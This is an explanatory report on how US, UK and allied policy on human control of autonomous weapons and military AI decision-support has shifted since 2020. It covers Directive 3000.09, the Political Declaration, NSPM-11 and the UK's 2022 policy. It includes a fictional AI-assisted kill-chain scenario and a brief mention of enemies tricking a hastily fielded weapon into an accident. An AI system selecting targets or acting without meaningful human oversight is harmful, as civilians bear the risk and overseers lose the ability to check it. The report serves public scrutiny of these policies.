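# Human control in military AI policy: the retreat from "human in the loop" and the case for a binding legal principle

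## What does "human in the loop" mean in a military attack?

Armed forces use computers to find, choose and strike targets, and the best-known assurance governments have given about this is that a human will stay "in the loop". This means that a system uses force only after a person has approved that particular engagement, which is a single use of force against a target or a defined group of targets. Officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere gave the public this assurance for years. Since about 2020 their statements have moved towards supervision, "appropriate" judgment or human involvement by exception, while many governments and campaign groups have pressed for a treaty that would make human control a legal duty.

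The phrase comes from engineering, where a machine in a control loop measures something, acts, and measures again. DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop* that in 1965 M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Many soldiers now have in mind a different cycle, devised by the American fighter pilot John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act.

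### In, on and out of the loop

Pedelty's two categories became three once machines could act alone while a person watched. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the campaign group wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, defined them for robotic weapons:

- Human in the loop: the weapon needs a command from a person before it can select a target and attack it.
- Human on the loop: the weapon picks targets and attacks them by itself, while an operator watches and can override it.
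- Human out of the loop: the weapon picks targets and attacks them with no human involvement at all.

South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, which the army began testing on the border with North Korea in 2010, had a human in the loop. It detected people by heat and movement and alerted a command centre, where soldiers could speak to the intruder and decide whether to fire. An engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, first installed on a ship in 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries generally run guns of this type with a human on the loop, who can cancel or suspend an attack. A landmine is the plainest case of a human out of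 the loop, because once somebody has laid it, the victim sets it off.

### One attack, stage by stage

Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to striking it a "kill chain". Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional attack that relies on technology already used in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

An army's algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town and in one month flag twelve sites of unusual activity. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army starts tracking every phone that enters the centre. When a new phone appears, an analyst chooses to investigate it. The phone sends a text message, which software translates. The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is away, so the analyst relies on the machine translation. It contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency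 procedure.

Next, software identifies the phone's user as Christo, a 30-year-old man. Based on his calls, social media contacts and movements on camera, it scores the likelihood that he belongs to the opposing army at seven out of ten. The system classes anyone who scores seven or more as a member. The army's procedure requires a human decision at this point, so the analyst must confirm or reject the rating. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms it.

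Unit command signs off quickly and sends a surveillance drone. The drone's software labels four people loading crates into trucks as military-aged males. The analyst concludes that the crates are probably linked to recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike goes up before the convoy can leave. This completes target selection. At the approval stage, a commander can approve the strike, reject it, or wait for better information.

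The weapon determines how much a person still decides during the strike. If a drone crew releases a missile at one of those trucks, there is a human in the loop. If the commander instead sends a weapon to search the road for any vehicle that looks like a military truck, an operator who watches it and can abort is on the loop. If that weapon has no link back to anyone, the human is out of the loop. During the assessment after the strike, software can help estimate the damage, and people decide whether to attack again and whether to investigate a mistake.

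A promise to keep a human in the loop applies to the approval of force. It does not specify who checks the translation, who set the threshold at seven, or how much time the analyst gets, although all of these affected what reached the commander.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In the ICRC's account, its sensors detect signals such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and the weapon strikes when these match a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the specific object and probably will not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The term covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as weapons with a human out of it. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the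 US Defense Department's policy, Directive 3000.09, uses the term in the same broad way.

Many ordinary missiles steer themselves, so the line between them and lethal autonomous weapons must be drawn carefully. In September 2026 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body that drafts possible rules on these weapons, drew it at the choice of target. According to a UN transcript, the chair distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to engage. In the second case, the weapon still fits the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon.

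A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who formally make the decision. The translation tool, the scoring system and the image recognition in the Airwars story are all examples. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) found that autonomous weapons act only during a mission, whereas decision support can also help to draw up target lists beforehand and assess damage afterwards. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, but if decision-support software makes the same mistake, somebody has to believe it and act on it before anyone is harmed.

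One machine can fall into both categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on how a military configures and commands it, as well as on its design.

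Autonomy also differs from artificial intelligence. Autonomy means that a machine performs a task without human input. AI is a family of techniques, many of which learn from data, for producing predictions, recommendations or decisions. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes purely mechanical devices, and even landmines. Much military AI, meanwhile, does not fire weapons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, that combines satellite, radar and social media data and answers analysts' questions in plain English. A rule about autonomous weapons would therefore cover some weapons without AI and could miss most of the AI that a targeting staff uses.

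### Where the loop begins and ends

The three categories are hard to apply because a person's category depends on which tasks count as part of the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop the vocabulary, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it detects an obstruction ahead. If the loop is the whole task of driving, including steering and the decision to turn the system on, the driver is in the loop. If the loop is only the management of speed and distance, the driver is watching a machine do it and is on the loop, even though the car and the driver's behaviour are the same.

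DiNapoli also considers the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed "loyal wingman" that the US Air Force is developing to fly with crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said in 2022 that the crewed aircraft would be "calling plays", as in American football. DiNapoli doubts that giving the order puts the pilot in the loop, since nobody thinks a football coach is in the play merely for having called it, and is tempted to put the pilot on the loop instead. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. The pilot's role is even harder to classify if the uncrewed aircraft briefly leaves its task to deal with a threat to the pilot.

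Older weapons raise the same difficulty. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), an essay in the US magazine Providence, gives the example of the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which later switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to hit it. A human is in the loop if the loop means the release, but not if it means the final interception. DiNapoli cites James Baker's broader argument that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine, a reading under which the phrase excludes no weapon.

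The Human Rights Watch definitions narrow the choice because they define the loop as selecting a target and delivering force. The AMRAAM pilot picked the target and so is in the loop. The pilot with the loyal wingman is in the loop if each engagement needs approval, and at most on the loop if the order was to clear an area. The definitions still barely address the quality of the human's involvement. DiNapoli remarks that a person counts as in or on the loop whether awake or asleep at the switch. Human Rights Watch recognized the problem in 2012 and classed weapons with very limited human supervision as effectively out of the loop. Dissatisfaction on this point led to the proposed standard of "meaningful human control", which requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to direct it and answer for it.

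### What the law asks of an attacker

An attack must comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, whether or not a human is in the loop. Three duties under this law recur in debates about autonomous weapons.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. The law protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it also protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A community centre is a civilian object and becomes a lawful target only if it is used or intended for military purposes. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule gives no formula for comparing the two, so somebody has to weigh them. Precautions require attackers to check the target, choose a weapon and a moment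 that spare civilians where feasible, and call off the strike if the target turns out to be protected.

In the fictional attack, the commander would have to determine whether the crates hold weapons, who else is in or near the building, and whether there is time to find a translator. With an autonomous weapon, the user has to do much of this work earlier. The ICRC holds that before activating the weapon, users must judge every strike it could make across the whole area and period in which it is active, because they will not choose the individual targets later. It acknowledges that views differ on when an "attack" legally begins.

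The weapons review comes before any of this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that acquires or develops a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess the weapon in its expected uses but do not approve individual attacks, for which commanders remain responsible. The article binds only states that have joined the protocol, and some, including Turkey and the United States, have not.

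### Policy, declaration and binding law

Some commitments to human control are much more binding than others. An internal policy is an instruction from a government to its own staff. One example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09. The deputy secretary of defense approved it and cancelled the 2012 version in the same act. Officials who ignore a policy may face discipline, but no foreign government can claim a breach of law, and the department can rewrite the policy without asking the legislature.

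A political declaration is a public statement of intent by one or more states, such as the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023. A government that breaks it loses credibility but breaches no legal duty. Binding law includes national statutes, customary rules that develop from accepted state practice, and treaties, which oblige the states that join them. States can leave treaties, but they have to do so openly and by a set procedure. Several European countries recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia.

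Strong wording does not make a text legally binding. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate told the Group of Governmental Experts in September 2026 that its draft created no new legal obligations and used "must" only for duties that each state already had.

### Three meanings of "erosion"

Critics often say that human control over weapons is eroding. "Eroding" can refer to three separate events, and evidence of one does not prove another.

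A rule may disappear because a government repeals it or leaves the treaty that contains it. Showing this requires comparing the old text with the new one and checking that the old text required what people remember.

Officials may also change what they say. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop." In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was speaking about keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision when he said, "I don't think that's possible anymore." DiNapoli reads such remarks as a shift in the Pentagon's approach. But Pelini was discussing the rules for one kind of system and Martell was discussing autonomous decisions in general, so the difference between their remarks is weak evidence that any rule had changed.

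Finally, practice may change while the rule and its wording stay the same. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons today strike missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and that almost all have a supervisor who can intervene. It also reports that militaries are investing in swarms, in AI for targeting and in weapons for a wider range of targets and situations. A force could move a weapon from the open sea to a public road, or cut an analyst's checking time from an hour to three minutes, without changing its policy. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because militaries classify many details of how these systems work.

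## Did the United States ever require a human in the loop, and what has changed?

The United States has never had a general rule that a person must approve each engagement. Its explicit promise of a human in the loop covers nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the Pentagon's standard since 2012 has been "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon that picks its own targets can meet it. Officials have often described the policy as stricter than it is, and a Pentagon official did so again in June 2026.

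### The 2012 directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its central clause required developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The clause did not specify whether they had to exercise that judgment before each engagement or could do so once, when a commander released the weapon.

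A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft is one example. Three kinds of weapon could go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval procedures:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defended crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that a person supervised them and they did not select humans as targets;
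- autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Anything else needed the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They had to confirm that the design allowed for human judgment, and that the weapon would finish an engagement within the time its commander intended or, if it could not, would stop or request instructions from an operator. They also checked the safeguards against failure, the test plans and a legal review. An autonomous weapon that targeted people was therefore permissible if all three officials approved it at both stages.

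One clause came close to requiring a human in the loop. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact with its operators, it could engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone that began selecting and attacking its own targets when the enemy jammed its radio link would not have met this condition. But the condition applied only to using the ordinary procedures, so the drone's developers could still have applied for senior approval.

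### What the 2023 revision changed

The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly because it gained ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for the review process and a working group to advise on it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Some of the smaller edits affect how much human involvement the policy guarantees.

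| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Same standard |
| Limits on an engagement | Time frame must match the commander's intentions | Time frame, geographic area and other constraints must match them |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those that protect crewed bases and platforms and do not select humans as targets | Also those that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment is the only permitted target |
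| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No equivalent clause |
| Waiver for urgent need | Deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review | Deputy secretary can waive the senior review; no stated exception for the legal review |

The wider exemption has the clearest practical effect. In 2012 a supervised automatic gun was exempt from senior review if it protected a crewed ship, but not an uncrewed boat. Since 2023 both uses have been exempt. These guns still have a human on the loop, because the exemption covers only weapons that an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage.

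The missing communications clause matters less than it first appears. Under the US Department of Defense's 2023 text, a weapon can skip review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to choose targets after losing its communications link has such a mode, so it needs senior approval, as it would have in 2012. But the Pentagon did drop an explicit statement of what uncrewed weapons should do by default.

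The waiver could let an urgent request bypass the three senior officials and their checks on human judgment. But it does not extend to a separate paragraph of the 2023 directive that requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they acquire or modify, so an urgent request should still undergo legal review.

Another edit removed the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon without changing its meaning. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists published at the time, referred to further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition refers to "an operator", which the 2023 glossary defines as a person.

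Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US legislature, that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had gone through it since. The lack of known reviews could mean that the Pentagon had developed no weapon that needed one, that programme managers had avoided such weapons, or that the reviews were secret.

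The directive also has a limited scope. As the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School pointed out, it binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. It excludes mines, and since 2023 it has expressly excluded autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A decision-support system that scores suspects for an analyst would normally fall outside it, even if the score leads to a strike.

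### The deletion of "loss of control"

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also objected that the 2023 directive dropped the phrase "loss of control". The 2012 version had repeatedly told officials to guard against failures that could lead to "loss of control" of a weapon. The two organisations linked the change to US delegates' repeated opposition to the word "control" in diplomatic talks. They defended the word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

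The 2023 text did drop the phrase, but the phrase had a narrower meaning than the criticism suggests. In several places the 2012 text refers to loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy or a hacker taking over the weapon. The 2023 text still covers unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Elsewhere the 2012 text refers only to loss of control of the system, which could include a weapon that goes wrong on its own. The 2023 text covers this through its rules on failures and unintended engagements, and through a new principle that the military must be able to disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour.

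None of the deleted passages required a person to approve an attack or to keep control of a weapon after launch. Deleting them made the directive consistent with the American position in treaty talks, where the choice between "control" and "judgment" affects what states might have to do.

### Two versions of the Political Declaration

The United States made a similar edit in public the same year. It published the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and a revised version in November for other states to endorse. The revision removed a sentence under which states should maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons.

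The wording on people who develop and use military AI also weakened. The February version said they should exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", and the November version dropped the quoted phrase. It keeps a reference to a responsible human chain of command and still calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

Neither version of the declaration promised a human in the loop for conventional weapons. Dropping the sentence on nuclear weapons did not change US policy, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. But the United States lost the chance to have other governments publicly accept the same limit through the declaration.

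### The rule that officials described

The Providence essay of November 2024 says that when audience members at conferences on military AI worry about machines choosing targets, defence officials often reply that department policy will always keep a human in the loop. The essay objects that this has never been the policy. It identifies only one mention of a human in the loop in the department's strategies and policies, the 2022 promise about nuclear weapons.

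After leaving government, Horowitz (2025) made the same correction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writing that the words "human in the loop" were intentionally left out of Directive 3000.09. By his account, many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside thought the department was stockpiling them.

Horowitz's examples show that the "judgment" standard does not require a person to approve each engagement. In one, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches a missile into an area where communications do not work. The missile uses image-recognition software to find a target and attacks it, and nobody can overrule it after launch. In another, a commander sends future uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft fire once they have identified the bombers. He counts both as human judgment because an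 accountable person authorised the force beforehand. If a human in the loop must choose the target or approve the engagement, neither example has one.

Horowitz does not expect every such weapon to pass review. He thinks it would be easier to show that a weapon can reliably recognise ships or aircraft than to show that it can tell whether an individual person is a combatant. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight than an aircraft, because it would face a greater variety of targets and circumstances.

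Horowitz has an interest in this argument, because his office rewrote the directive and he believes the supposed rule is slowing the adoption of useful weapons. But the directive's text supports him, and so do readers with other aims. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want a treaty that requires human control, and they criticise the directive because it does not clearly require such control. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* also explains that the requirement for human judgment does not mean a weapon operates with a human in the loop.

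Horowitz defines "judgment" as an informed human decision before the use of force, with a person who remains accountable, but the directive contains no such definition. A later official could therefore accept a less informed decision, or one made much longer before the attack, without changing the wording of the central clause.

Horowitz offers two reasons why officials kept describing a rule that did not exist. One is that senior people in a large organisation sometimes make statements that differ from policy. He recalls an Air Force official who promised "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government has consistently opposed because it implies more supervision than many existing weapons receive. The other is that "loop" can refer to the whole operation or to a single shot. A general who means that somebody always authorises the mission can sincerely say a human is in the loop, while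 the audience imagines a person approving each strike.

### What officials have said since 2020

In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, spoke of moving from humans "in" the loop to humans "on" the loop. He was giving a commander's view of where the military should go. The directive had already allowed supervised autonomous weapons for eight years, and the Navy's Phalanx gun had operated that way for decades.

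In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini said the military lacked authority to take humans out of the loop. He was describing a limit on weapons used against drones, and his remark fits the 2012 directive if "out of the loop" means without supervision. A base could use an automatic gun against drones without senior review if somebody supervised it, but an unsupervised gun needed special approval. His remark would be wrong as a statement about all weapons, because the three senior officials could grant that approval.

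In 2024, Craig Martell said that a human could no longer be in the loop for every autonomous decision. His remark contradicted the popular promise of a human in the loop, but the directive had never required one for every decision.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to become an "AI-first" force and ordered that companies selling it AI models accept "any lawful use", as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to keep safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Because Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law, a contract allowing "any lawful use" does not by itself oblige the Pentagon to keep the directive's standard of judgment, although officials must follow the directive while it is in force.

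In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official revived the old assurance, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that established policies ensured a human was always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The official cited Directive 3000.09 for the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. The directive contains no such statement, and it allows for weapons that need no operator in the loop.

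These statements do not show a steady retreat. O'Shaughnessy and Martell wanted or expected less direct human involvement, but the 2026 assurance was broader than Pelini's remark five years earlier.

### The June 2026 order

The assurance to NOTUS came while the policy it relied on was under review. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove unnecessary barriers to its deployment. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a further review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

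The order requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and it requires AI across the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The order does not mention a human in the loop or the standard of appropriate human judgment. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it.

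"Controllability" is defined separately as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition. A weapon whose operators correct its software only after a bad strike might also meet it, because the definition does not require them to be able to intervene before the weapon fires. The order also makes commanders accountable, but the paragraph that does so lists duties concerning free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not assign responsibility for individual attacks.

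The order also cancelled National Security Memorandum 25, President Joe Biden's 2024 policy on AI and national security, and its associated guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as revoking certain restrictions. One of these, in the framework that accompanied the memorandum, had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The new order contains no equivalent prohibition. It does not mention the separate promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which was a Pentagon policy.

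Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to the deaths of American troops, allies and civilians. He added that the United States might lose access to a foreign base after a single accident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and in mid-June he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing.

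Horowitz was less worried. He expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the new text contained, and saw more value in a law that put human decisions at the centre of the use of force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, had the opposite concern to Gallego's, that new technology could make any policy obsolete within six months. Annual reviews would address that problem, but they would also give the Pentagon a regular opportunity to change the standard of human judgment without a vote in Congress, where committees were drafting bills to write parts of the directive into law.

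The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still arguing over what the update should do. The directive could have changed without a public announcement. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to it, but notifying a committee is not the same as publishing the change. The presidential order also provides for a classified annex. On the public record, the 2023 text remains in force and under review.

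### Autonomous Warfare Command

While that review was pending, the Pentagon began to build an organisation that would use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth announced plans for the command in a speech on 30 September 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, but it needs authorisation from Congress.

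A one-page Pentagon memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) made it public on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project's leaders were to send instructions to the armed forces by 4 December and consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the memo provides for the defense secretary to delegate existing powers.

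The mission in the memo is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and deliver "persistent combat power". Vincent's account includes no provision on human judgment. That is weak evidence of any change, since a planning memo would not normally set rules for using force, and many uncrewed systems have remote pilots. Directive 3000.09 also applies to every combatant command, so it would bind the new one unless the Pentagon amends the directive.

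A second memo deals more directly with the approval of weapons. On 5 November Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone defences as a "risk of inaction". He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo kept legal reviews, and Vincent reports nothing in it that removes an operator. But it makes a request harder to refuse than to approve, in the same field where Pelini had described a firm limit five years earlier.

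### Has human control eroded?

The United States has never had a human-in-the-loop rule for conventional weapons, so it has not repealed one. The 2023 revision loosened some conditions on autonomous weapons and tightened others, such as the requirement to keep an engagement within a geographic area. The best example of a rule that disappeared is the nuclear prohibition in Biden's framework, a presidential instruction that the next president could withdraw.

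Official language has changed more than the directive has, but unevenly. The Political Declaration is the strongest evidence, because its two versions can be compared line by line and the later one commits states to less. Remarks by individual officials are weaker evidence, because some officials dropped the promise of a human in the loop while others kept making it.

Erosion in practice is the hardest to judge because, as DefenseScoop noted, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review. Oversight seems not to be keeping up with the department's plans. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget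 request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, although a Senate bill would give that office more work on autonomous weapons.

Having fewer overseers and testers makes it easier for a poorly designed weapon to reach a unit. But staffing levels don't show how often a person now approves a target, how long that person has to decide, or how many weapons fire in an automatic mode. The Pentagon could publish figures on all three without changing its policy, and those figures would be better evidence of whether human control has eroded than any of its officials' statements about the human in the loop.

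## How have Britain and other countries changed their position?

Britain used to promise that its weapons would always operate under human control. Since 2022 it has called for "context-appropriate human involvement", which commanders can sometimes provide by setting a weapon's limits before they launch it. That was still the policy in 2026, when a defence minister spoke publicly of taking people out of the loop and the armed forces were spending heavily on faster targeting. Several of Britain's allies also reject weapons beyond human control but do not specify how much control is enough.

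### A narrow definition of autonomy

In 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine that could understand its commander's intent, perceive its surroundings and choose its own way of bringing about the desired result. The ministry called simpler machines "automated", meaning that they followed programmed rules and behaved predictably. Under these definitions, a drone that searched a road and attacked anything resembling a tank could count as automated, although the Pentagon and the Red Cross would both class it as an autonomous weapon system.

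The ministry kept the definition in its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft and added assurances that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that people would always control the operation of its weapons. The first assurance committed the ministry to little, because the definition required a machine to understand a commander's intent and no existing machine could. A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence objected in 2018 that the definition differed from those of other governments, but the ministry declined to change it.

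The second assurance was more demanding, and it seems to have matched Britain's use of armed drones at the time. The Register (2018), a technology news site, described rules of engagement under which only humans could authorise the firing of a weapon. Even the campaign group Drone Wars UK accepted in its report *Off the Leash* that people still controlled armed drones' use of force. The group worried about the next generation, including Taranis, an experimental aircraft that could plot its own route around an area while searching for targets. It also warned that the rules "could change". Rules of engagement are a government's orders to its own forces, so the government could have changed them without a vote in Parliament.

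### What the 2022 policy allows

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets the current standard. It does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The ministry's examples of such involvement are real-time supervision, which puts a human on the loop, and control "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

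The second option permits much more. Suppose an officer programs a drone to search a particular stretch of road for a particular type of vehicle, and sets how long it should search. The drone then loses contact, finds a vehicle of that type and destroys it. The officer was out of the loop from launch but had set the parameters, so the ministry could still find the human involvement appropriate.

The ministry argued that constant supervision could be an unnecessary constraint. It gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship may need defences that fire faster than a person can react. This is one of the easiest uses of autonomy to justify, since the targets are missiles and there may be few civilians nearby. But the policy does not limit the use of preset parameters to ships, to defence or to targets that are objects rather than people. Officials are to decide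 how much autonomy to allow case by case, as systematically as they conduct weapons reviews.

The ministry had a reasonable case for this flexibility. It feared that limits set too early would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It also wrote that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable", made teams of people and machines its default, and accepted that some ideas might prove impossible to deliver responsibly. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* called the requirement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That goes slightly too far, because a weapon that chose its own targets without supervision or preset limits would be hard to reconcile with the text. But the group is right that outsiders cannot use the requirement to predict which weapons the ministry would refuse.

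The move from "always under human control" in 2017 to "context-appropriate human involvement" in 2022 is the best British example of a written assurance becoming weaker. However, the 2017 doctrine was never law and did not define control. The 2022 policy still refers to "rigorous human control", which the ministry maintains people can exercise without watching the weapon in real time. Britain had therefore put in writing that control could end at launch, but it had not repealed any requirement to approve every engagement.

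Britain kept its older assurance about fully autonomous weapons but changed what the term means. It told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no such weapons and no intention of developing them, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. By then, Britain defined "fully autonomous" as operating without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The new definition covers simple machines that the old one left out. It also makes the assurance nearly circular, because Britain promises not to build weapons that fail its own test, and its officials decide case by case which weapons pass.

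### The Lords ask for caution

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, set up in 2023, asked witnesses whether Britain should adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Watts answered in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that there was no universally agreed definition and was unlikely to be one, because governments and other groups favour definitions that suit their interests. Watts still offered a broad definition, much like the Pentagon's.

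The committee's December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, asked the government to adopt a definition and to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use. The government replied in February 2024 that its approach was already cautious. It refused to adopt a definition and kept the 2022 standard.

A government has a practical reason to avoid defining these weapons while states are still negotiating over them, since a domestic definition could limit its diplomats' options. But the refusal also makes the policy harder to scrutinise. If the UK Ministry of Defence does not say which weapons count as autonomous, Parliament cannot ask how many the ministry owns or what human involvement each one has. The ministry did issue internal rules in 2024, titled *Dependable AI*, which it describes as its principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

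### The regulatory review of February 2026

On 20 February 2026 the ministry began to review its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its call for evidence does not suggest that the requirement for human control was under review. A later Financial Times account could give that impression, because it mentioned the review while describing officials who wanted to reopen the debate on human control.

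The UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) mainly covers safety and operational regulations, from development and testing to deployment. It asked companies which rules took too much time or money and what stopped them testing or deploying their products. It did not mention human control, the law of armed conflict or the 2022 policy. Respondents could submit examples of any other policy that added time or cost, so a manufacturer could have complained about human involvement, but no question asked about it. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, gave MPs a similarly narrow account in July, saying that the ministry wanted to ease the burden on industry and encourage innovation, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*.

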